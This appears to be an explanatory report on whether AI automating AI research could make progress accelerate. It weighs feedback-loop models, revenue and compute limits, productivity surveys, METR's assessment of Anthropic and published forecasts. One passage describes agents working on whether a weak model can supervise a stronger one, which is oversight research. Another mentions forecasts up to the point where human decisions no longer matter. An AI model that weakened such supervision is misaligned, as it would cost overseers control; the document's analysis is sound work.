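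A government that watched only the economy might miss this, because growth and employment could look normal while AI systems became extremely good at breaking into computers. Some measures of AI capability could instead lead it to overestimate progress. Ord compares METR's time horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails. Raising a system's success rate from 99% to 100% takes it from failing about once in every 100 tasks to never failing, which sends the measure to infinity. An infinite time horizon would show perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system could still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

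Chan and colleagues point out that society would have more time to respond if AI became superhuman in a few fields long before it did so generally. But rapid progress in a few fields could spread to others. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to score well on benchmarks might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while in use. Either could ease much of the data shortage that slows progress in other fields.

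Governments could watch for this by tracking results on work that a computer can check separately from results on work that a person must judge. A widening gap between the two would suggest that the acceleration was narrow. If the gap then began to close without a large increase in human-made data, the acceleration would probably be spreading, and the extra time to respond would be running out.

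## Can revenue, capital and public consent sustain the growth?

A company that earns more can ease several of the shortages that hold AI research back by buying more chips, paying more experts for training data and running more experiments at once. If revenue from better models is enough to fund further improvements, progress could keep accelerating even if software research alone couldn't sustain that acceleration.

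### One company or the whole economy

This loop can run inside one company or through the whole economy. In the wider version, AI makes businesses more productive, and some of the extra output goes into chip factories, power stations and data centres.

The company loop is faster because a company can raise money soon after a successful release, long before its customers become more productive. It can also buy more chips without raising their price much, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. But when every company wants more chips at once, chipmakers have to build more factories. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours expects the loops through chips and robots to play out over five to twenty years.

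The slower feedback loops, through chip technology and chip production, may be more dependable than the software loop. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson and colleagues estimate the chance that each loop could sustain an acceleration by itself at 50% for software, about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements, but their order makes sense because chip research has an unusually good record, and making more chips takes more factories rather than new ideas.

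### Weak loops can be strong together

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson and colleagues combine the loops in one model of a network of research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

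In symbols, let *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on be the things that accumulate, such as the quality of software and the stock of chips. Let *M*ᵢⱼ be the percentage by which additions to *X*ᵢ speed up when *X*ⱼ rises by 1%. These numbers form a matrix *M*, and growth accelerates if:

ρ(M) > 1

Here ρ(*M*) is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the network as a whole amplifies its own growth.

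Suppose there are two sectors, software and chips. A 1% improvement in either speeds up further progress in the same sector by 0.6% and in the other by 0.5%. Growth in either sector alone would fade, because 0.6 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 0.6% + 0.5% = 1.1%, and growth accelerates. If the effect of each sector on the other were 0.3% instead of 0.5%, the total would be 0.9% and growth would fade.

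Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. In it, growth becomes infinite (a singularity) within six years if software research is fully automated and the other sectors are only 5% automated.

That result depends on several assumptions. The simulation takes full automation of software research as given, which is the hardest part. Extra output must fund more research rather than go to consumers or shareholders, and automation must advance fast enough to overcome any bottlenecks. Past trends must also be a good guide to automated research, though they come from a period when companies were buying chips very rapidly. The 5% is presumably enough because fully automated software research is already close to sustaining itself. The six years are best read as a sign of very fast growth rather than literally infinite growth.

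Cunningham and colleagues apply the same condition to AI companies. With simpler symbols than theirs, it is:

s + y(t + d) + yce > 1

- *s* is the strength of the software loop alone;
- *y* is the percentage rise in available money when AI capabilities rise by 1%;
- *t* and *d* are the percentage rises in capabilities from 1% more training compute and 1% more data;
- *c* is the percentage rise in capabilities from 1% better algorithms;
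- *e* is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve with 1% more computing power for experiments and automated researchers.

A rough calculation shows how differently the condition works out for a company and for an economy. If AI makes researchers four times as productive, as staff at Anthropic estimated, *s* is about 0.6. If capabilities are also measured so that *t* and *c* are both 1, data is left out, and *e* is two-thirds (the share of research costs that goes on computing power), *y* has to be above 0.24.

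Each year, AI companies' revenues have roughly tripled, while algorithms have become about three times as efficient and training compute has grown about 4.5-fold, for a combined gain of 13.5-fold. Dividing the logarithm of 3 by the logarithm of 13.5 gives a *y* of about 0.4, comfortably above the threshold. But if AI only doubles researchers' productivity, *s* is about 0.3, the threshold is also about 0.4, and the company loop only just sustains itself. The true *y* is probably lower too, since revenue also grows through sales work and as more customers hear about the product.

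For the economy as a whole, *y* is close to 0. Even if AI had added 1% to output in a year of 13.5-fold gains, *y* would be 0.004.

### What the accounts show

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's expectations, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Annualised revenue extends a recent period's sales over a whole year, but OpenAI wouldn't tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. Revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters, a pace that would multiply it fivefold in a year. OpenAI's operating loss last quarter was $13.5 billion, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

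Two months is a short time, and insiders partly blame OpenAI's flat revenue on the poor reception of one model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI also says its annualised revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter. Some of its customers may have moved to rivals, which would hurt OpenAI but not the industry's loop. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, and its shares now trade 45% above the offer price. Still, a newer model brought OpenAI no extra revenue for two months, so *y* can fall to about 0 without warning.

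Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies finance their spending largely with outside investment rather than revenue, so it depends on what investors expect models to earn later. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, which would use up a full year of revenue at the current rate. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

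The companies that own the data centres are also running short of spare cash. The Decoder reports that infrastructure spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle is growing by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow is growing by about 23%. Spending overtook cash flow in the second quarter of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). If both trends continued from that point, spending would be 1.4 times cash flow after one year and 1.9 times after two, and the companies would have to cover the difference by borrowing, selling shares or using savings. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

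Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) is more optimistic. It examines how Anthropic pays for its data centres and concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to stop frontier computing power growing in the near future. The big technology companies are still very profitable, and until recently AI companies could sell more computing power than they had. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending wasn't buying enough to meet demand, because usage was rising faster than costs were falling. So there is probably enough money to sustain this rate of growth for the next year or two, but not for many more years unless AI earns far more.

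Productivity gains in the wider economy offer little support for the growth so far. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Official figures may miss some of the benefit, since people value chatbots at much more than they pay for them, but that extra value doesn't give AI companies revenue to spend on chips.

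### Spending can't outgrow the economy for long

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The capacity to run AI agents, which automated researchers need, has grown faster, by 4.6-fold in a year.

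Most of this growth comes from spending more money. Spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI points out that producing computing power much faster would take dramatic economic changes. If spending kept growing by 70% a year, it would reach $14 trillion in five years and $41 trillion in seven. The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year and invests about a quarter of that, so AI spending would have to displace other investment, such as housing, long before the seventh year.

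Cunningham and colleagues call this the danger that "we 'run out of GDP'". Computing power would still grow, because each generation of chips provides more computing power for the same money. But once spending grew only as fast as the economy, computing power would grow only a little faster than chips improved.

AI could in theory raise the limit by making the economy grow faster. 80,000 Hours describes a model by Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 each push economic growth to 30% a year. Even that rate would be less than half the current growth rate of spending on AI infrastructure.

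The leading AI companies can delay the problem by taking a larger share of the world's chips, since most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. If their share were a third, they could at most triple it. With total capacity growing 2.5-fold a year, tripling their share would increase their computing power as much as about 14 months of growth.

A slowdown in computing power could delay forecasts by years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithms improve only through experiments, so that progress depends on computing power for training and for research. Both computing power and METR's time horizon had grown at steady rates since 2019. From this they derive a simple rule:

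future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

If computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the first AI system that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For a system that succeeds 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years.

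A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months for two years and every 14 months after that. A milestone six doublings away arrives after 60 months instead of 42, a delay of 18 months. One eight doublings away arrives after 88 months instead of 56, a delay of 32 months.

To test the idea, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family used the same algorithms but different amounts of computing power. On logarithmic scales, a single slope for both families accounted for about 91% of the variation within each family, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

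The dates are already doubtful. Whitfill and colleagues started from a doubling time of seven months, but since 2023 it has been about 131 days. The horizon's growth sped up while growth in chip sales was slowing. This counts against a rule that ties the two together, but doesn't refute it, because the leading companies' own research compute may have grown faster than total sales. The model also rules out a software explosion by assumption, as Whitfill and colleagues say, and this is a bigger limitation. The delays therefore apply only to the slow scenario and don't show how likely that scenario is.

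### Permission to build and to sell

People can refuse a data centre even when a company has the money to build it. According to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite, local opposition stopped at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects worth $85 billion have been cancelled in three years.

That is only about 12% of the $730 billion that Wall Street expected companies to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone. A developer that loses one site can also try another county or country, so some of the cancelled capacity will reappear elsewhere. So far, local opposition has delayed growth more than it has limited it. It would matter much more if it led to state or national limits, because developers would then have fewer places to go.

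Bigger sites also give more people a reason to object. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Five more years at that pace would multiply the record by 64. Power lines and power stations take years to build, and people living nearby also have a say in whether they go ahead.

Governments can also interrupt the loop after a model is finished. Cunningham and colleagues think the Trump administration's reaction to Claude Mythos Preview, after its earlier hands-off approach, is a reason to take political barriers more seriously. Even a small obstacle to releasing models slows revenue and therefore chip purchases. If a company's revenue would otherwise triple each year, a rule that delayed everything by three months would leave it with about 24% less revenue at any given time.

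But such a rule acts on only one of the loops. If a company can't sell a model but can still use it for research, the software loop continues, and the company may even move the chips that would have served customers to research. To slow automated research, a government would also have to restrict internal use.

### If investment fell before automation was complete

Because so much of the spending depends on expectations, it could fall quickly. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12% the day after the report about OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI is having trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, even after reducing the amount it wanted.

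OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion this year and reportedly has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, it would last almost three years at this year's rate. But if the burn tripled each year, as OpenAI's spending on computing power has, the money would run out in about 16 months, around March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher.

A fall in investment would do the most damage while AI still does only part of the research. Suppose a company had to freeze its headcount and its stock of chips today. The table applies the growth equation for research to this case, with λ and β both equal to 1, again assuming AI has made researchers four times as productive.

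| | Yearly gain from software | Yearly gain from training compute | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the freeze | 3× | 4.5× | 13.5× |
| Just after the freeze | 3× | none | 3× |
| Two years later, with AI's help in research | 1.8× | none | 1.8× |
| Two years later, if AI didn't help | 1.4× | none | 1.4× |

More than half of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, disappears at once because training runs stop growing. The rest fades as ideas get harder to find. AI's help slows this decline but can't prevent it, because the software feedback loop is still too weak to sustain itself. Weaker progress would bring in less revenue and make investors more cautious, and the company might never finish automating its research.

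A real downturn would probably be milder than a freeze, since companies keep the chips they have. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of all the computing power ever sold was sold in the last twelve months. So if sales fell by half, the world's stock would still grow by about 30% over the next year, ignoring chips that wear out. Customers who cancelled would leave chips idle, which would be bad for whoever paid for them but could make experiments cheaper for everyone else. Alphabet and Amazon could also keep paying for research with money from their other businesses.

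If investment fell after AI had fully automated software research, however, progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, assuming returns to research effort of 1.4 and no shortage of experiments severe enough to stop it. A company would need only enough money for electricity, rent and repairs. A government that saw AI shares crash might reasonably conclude that the boom was over and relax, while a company with automated researchers and a few data centres it had already paid for kept improving its models faster than before.

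## What do measurements inside AI companies show so far?

A government that wanted to notice such a company in time would need evidence from inside it, because share prices wouldn't reveal the acceleration. AI companies have published some figures on how much code their staff produce, how much faster researchers feel they work, how many tasks agents finish and how quickly models improve. The amount of code is the easiest of these to measure and the least informative. How quickly models improve is closest to what a planner wants to know, but it is hard to measure, and most of the best evidence is secret.

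### Lines of code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Output per engineer had stayed flat for the company's first four years. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code rather than only suggest it. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

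Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has estimated how producing eight times as much code would affect research output. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In the simplest model, a researcher's output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The estimate changes little if other work is harder to replace with code, because if thinking and writing had been holding researchers back, they would have shifted their time to those tasks and wouldn't have produced eight times as much code.

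This reasoning holds only if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI tends to write more lines for the same job, and allowing for that could halve the eightfold increase. If AI also speeds up unimportant code the most, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have written otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on it, so it shouldn't be counted as four years of research saved.

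Kwa's central guess is that AI multiplies output per researcher by 2.5, and others at METR disagree with it. Even if it is right, research speeds up by less, because it also needs chips. Using a formula in which labour counts for slightly more than half of research progress, Kwa calculates that 2.8 times the output per researcher would make research only about 1.8 times as fast.

The number of experiments is a slightly more direct measure of research than the number of lines of code. At OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. But the company also had far more computing power than a year earlier, so it can't tell how much of the increase came from agents.

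### How much faster researchers feel

People can misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers, randomly deciding which of their tasks they could use AI for. AI made them about 20% slower, but afterwards they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

The trial is now out of date because it used models from early 2025 and programmers who were still learning to work with them. It still shows that people can be wrong about the direction of an effect as well as its size. Kwa reports that developers' preference for using AI ruled out another randomised trial. That preference suggests the tools have become more useful, although the programmers in the first trial also thought AI was helping.

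METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would take without AI) and value (how much more useful their work had become). The two can differ a lot. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour may have saved a week, but the dashboard may have added little to the project.

The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in value, depending on how METR worded the question. Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more. It could see finished work from two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also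 overrepresent enthusiasts.

Anthropic's staff report larger gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. The poll asked about projects they would have been working on anyway, which should have excluded most of the work, such as dashboards, that they took on only because they had AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

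According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the claim, taken literally, would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if all its technical staff could work four hours for every hour that passed, including in meetings and while thinking. The article calls this very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and lack of detail.

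*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. These were informal polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. The rise from 4 to 12 may not reflect a real threefold improvement, even if staff always exaggerated by the same factor, because the polls asked different questions and one result is a median and the other an average.

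### Tasks that agents finish

Records of completed work are less subjective. In September, OpenAI reported that its agents' success rates on research tasks had generally risen between January and July. The rise appeared at several task lengths, measured by how long a person would need. In October, agents still completed fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

Part of the increase could come from a change in what researchers delegate. Suppose, with invented numbers, agents succeed 80% of the time at monitoring training runs and 20% of the time at writing difficult code, and never get better at either. If monitoring rose from 10% to 40% of tasks, and writing difficult code made up the rest, the overall success rate would rise from 26% to 44%. Something like this may have happened, since OpenAI found that monitoring was one of the uses that grew notably between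 January and August.

The opposite bias is also possible, because researchers who trust their agents more give them harder work, which lowers the success rate even as the agents improve. Comparing only tasks of the same length doesn't fully solve this, because one three-hour task can be much harder than another. It would be better to give every new model the same set of old tasks, kept out of its training data, and to publish the results for each type of work.

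Grading is another weakness. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out cases with unclear outcomes. If those cases were failures more often than the others, the published rates are too high. A success rate also doesn't show how much help the agents had. In the months before the report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

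Doubling an agent's success rate can more than double the time it saves a researcher. For example, a three-hour task might take half an hour to explain to the agent and check afterwards, and the researcher has to do it alone if the agent fails. With a success rate of 25%, delegating the task saves 15 minutes on average. At 50%, it saves an hour, which is four times as much.

Anthropic reports a 76% success rate on its most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Claude itself judged the sessions, counting only clear successes that needed no correction. These rates aren't comparable with OpenAI's results, because the two companies sort and grade tasks differently.

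Anthropic has said that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development in September, which is the closest the company has come to measuring research done with only high-level supervision. The figure weights tasks by staff time, so its meaning depends heavily on when Anthropic measured that time. If Anthropic used current hours, tasks that people no longer spend time on count for almost nothing, and the 26% understates how much of the original work AI has taken over.

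In an April 2026 demonstration, Anthropic gave a group of AI agents an open safety problem, which was roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

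A model's ability to choose what to do next is harder to test. Claude Mythos Preview beat Anthropic's researchers on 64% of research decisions, but the comparison favored the model because Anthropic had picked 129 moments when a researcher was already known to have taken a detour. A model could do well on those and still make worse decisions than the researcher in ordinary work.

METR avoids the problem of changing tasks by testing every model on a common set. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. It was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that.

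Models are now near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, so METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours. Tasks that a computer can grade also leave out part of the job. When METR (2025) gave an older agent some of the real tasks from its programmer trial, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a human review.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

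None of these measures shows whether Anthropic is building better models sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most serious attempt so far to find out. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) is the source for these details and most of the figures below.

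Anthropic invited METR in but didn't pay it. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations, although it accepts free use of companies' models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with the earlier rate.

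| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in almost two. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index, such as how much harder one benchmark is than another. Varying those too widens the range, from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. Most of that widening comes from changing the assumption about difficulty, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

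METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's older models, which would make the rise since then look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.4 is the misleading figure.

Including models that Anthropic hadn't released affected the estimate. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump with no change of pace afterwards. METR dated each model from when most employees could use it, which is the right date for studying the feedback loop. METR saw scores for the unreleased models but never tried the models themselves.

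METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. In METR's interviews, one researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas, but another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

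The most capable models still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". So the acceleration METR measured came mainly from AI helping people do research rather than replacing them.

### Could something else have caused it?

The best alternative explanation is that Anthropic was late to adopt a technique that had already sped up OpenAI. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models at that time, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents weren't good enough then to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's pace changed by a similar amount a year later,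 so perhaps the cause was the same.

Epoch AI has found a similar pattern across the industry. Progress had sped up on three of the four capability measures it studied, and was two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among others.

This explanation fits what METR says about late 2025, but METR thinks AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Looking at OpenAI could help test the two explanations. Its researchers also use agents heavily, so if agents doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should have had a second acceleration on top of its first. According to nostalgebraist, public data show only one acceleration at each company. But OpenAI may have better models that it hasn't released, and it hasn't given METR the same data.

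Some of the rise may also have been a one-time jump rather than a change of pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit quite well if scores jumped with the first Mythos model and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. That would still be a considerable acceleration, but a forecast based on METR's steeper line would be too high, because extending that line would repeat the jump every year.

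It is also unclear whether AI helps researchers enough to explain a doubling in the pace of progress. Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from bigger training runs and half from better software. If training compute is growing no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need chips for experiments, and if labour and chips matter equally, tripling the pace of software progress without more chips takes nine times the labour.

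*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses this kind of reasoning to get a range of four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

Ten is close to the 12 in the emoji polls, but far above Kwa's 2.5 for the second quarter. Agents may have improved enormously in a few months, and Kwa counted only their help with code. Labour may also matter more than Cotra assumes, in which case a smaller boost would be enough. Or AI may have caused much less of the acceleration than METR thinks. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which of these explanations is right.

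### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that might settle the question. It had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR had the right to say when a removal mattered. METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

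Outsiders can therefore question the index, but they can't check the judgement based on the rest of the evidence, including why METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to take this finding on trust, although it is one of the most important for a planner.

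Publishing all the evidence might not settle the debate. METR says that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other companies speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is fair for details of training methods, which people who fear a race should be glad to see kept from rivals, but it is less convincing for broad totals. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

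A company can mislead people by publishing selectively, even if everything it publishes is true. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double, according to Brinsa. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic did acknowledge some doubt in the public version, and Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

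METR also depends on the company's goodwill for any future access, and acknowledges that it could lose that access by criticising redactions. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report. Congress could then check METR's judgement without Anthropic having to publish its methods.

### Why twice as fast isn't proof

Even if AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, the acceleration may not be self-sustaining. That would require the pace to keep rising without more people or chips. METR compared the average pace before October 2025 with the average since, which doesn't show whether the pace is still rising.

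If AI boosts research effort only once, the resulting speedup in software progress fades because ideas get harder to find. An example uses the growth equation for research with both exponents equal to 1 and assumes that growth in staff and chips is enough to triple software efficiency every year. If AI then doubles research effort once and never improves again, software progress is twice as fast at first. It slows to 1.4 times its original pace after six months and 1.2 times after a year. Keeping the pace doubled would require research effort to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold.

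If AI has kept Anthropic's pace doubled for most of a year, its help has probably been growing, which is more than many people expected. But the company was also hiring and adding chips throughout that time. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but it did not rule out a contribution from ordinary growth. Much of the progress could disappear if that growth stopped.

Better evidence of a self-sustaining acceleration would include:

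- the pace of improvement in each half-year, on tests that the newest models can't yet master, to show whether it goes from two times to three and then four;
- the growth of training compute, experimental compute, inference compute for research and staff over the same periods, so that outsiders can subtract their effects;
- yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency, separately for pretraining and post-training;
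- the time that finished experiments wait for people and that ideas wait for chips, to show whether a bottleneck is getting worse;
- the amount by which each new model raises the output of a research team.

The last of these is the most valuable, but also the easiest to get wrong if a company relies on asking people how they feel. A company could measure it by randomly giving some teams the newest model and others the previous one, while keeping their chips the same. Researchers who would refuse to work without AI might accept a slightly older model for a few weeks. If each point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself, a model that scores ten points higher would have to raise a team's output about fourfold. A fairly small trial could detect a difference that large.

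## How likely is each outcome, and how should a planner estimate it?

Published probabilities for an AI-driven acceleration range from 8% to well over half, partly because forecasters are answering different questions. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that people mean by AI "timelines", from the first system with a particular ability to the point after which human decisions no longer matter. The same person could, without contradiction, give 60% to one of these by 2028 and 5% to another.

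### What the forecasters were asked

Few surveys have asked about acceleration itself. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute did so in a pilot survey of eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten *superforecasters*, people with excellent records at predicting world events. Respondents estimated the chance that *effective compute* would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. Effective compute measures both the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling both counts as a fourfold increase.

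That condition requires progress to average three times its old pace for two years, such as a year at double the old pace followed by a year at four times. The cause doesn't matter, so a vast increase in spending on chips would also count, though both groups thought that unlikely.

METR also asked how particular discoveries would change the answers. When asked to assume that AI systems beat human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters raised their median from 8% to 18%, while the experts' median hardly moved, from 20% to 20.5%. But the experts thought a tripling would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. One group had eight people and the other ten, so one or two unusual answers could shift a median a long way, and METR treats the results as only suggestive.

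Most other forecasts are about what AI systems will be able to do. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a probability for a system able to build its own successor. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts two milestones defined in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). A *superhuman AI researcher* exists once a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A *top-expert-dominating AI* is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks. The group's November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

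| Date | Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | METR's experts | Effective compute grows at three times its earlier pace for two years before 2029 | 20% (median) |
| August 2025 | METR's superforecasters | The same | 8% (median) |
| May 2026 | Jack Clark | A system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 | 60% |
| August 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | 50% |
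| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | "likely" |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 | 35% to 65% |
| November 2026 | Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | somewhat under 50% |

The forecasts dated August 2026 or earlier came before METR's report on Anthropic. Kokotajlo had expected faster progress than anyone else in the AI Futures Project. After the report, the whole group moved to dates earlier than his previous forecast.

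Only the METR pilot covered the pace of progress. The other forecasts are about automation, which may or may not speed it up. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a similar objection to the step from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts in every field. That step may need data from outside AI research, and METR didn't study whether automated researchers could get it. So a planner can consistently accept everything METR found and still expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything) to take much longer.

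### If the acceleration compounds

A day after METR's report came out, Cotra made a naive extrapolation from it, which implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

According to *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Anthropic's models made about two years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, during the period in which research sped up. A gentler version of the calculation assumes that every further two years' worth of progress doubles the pace again. At the present doubled pace, the next two years' worth would take 12 months, the one after that six months, and the third three months. After those 21 months, progress would be 16 times as fast as before the speed-up.

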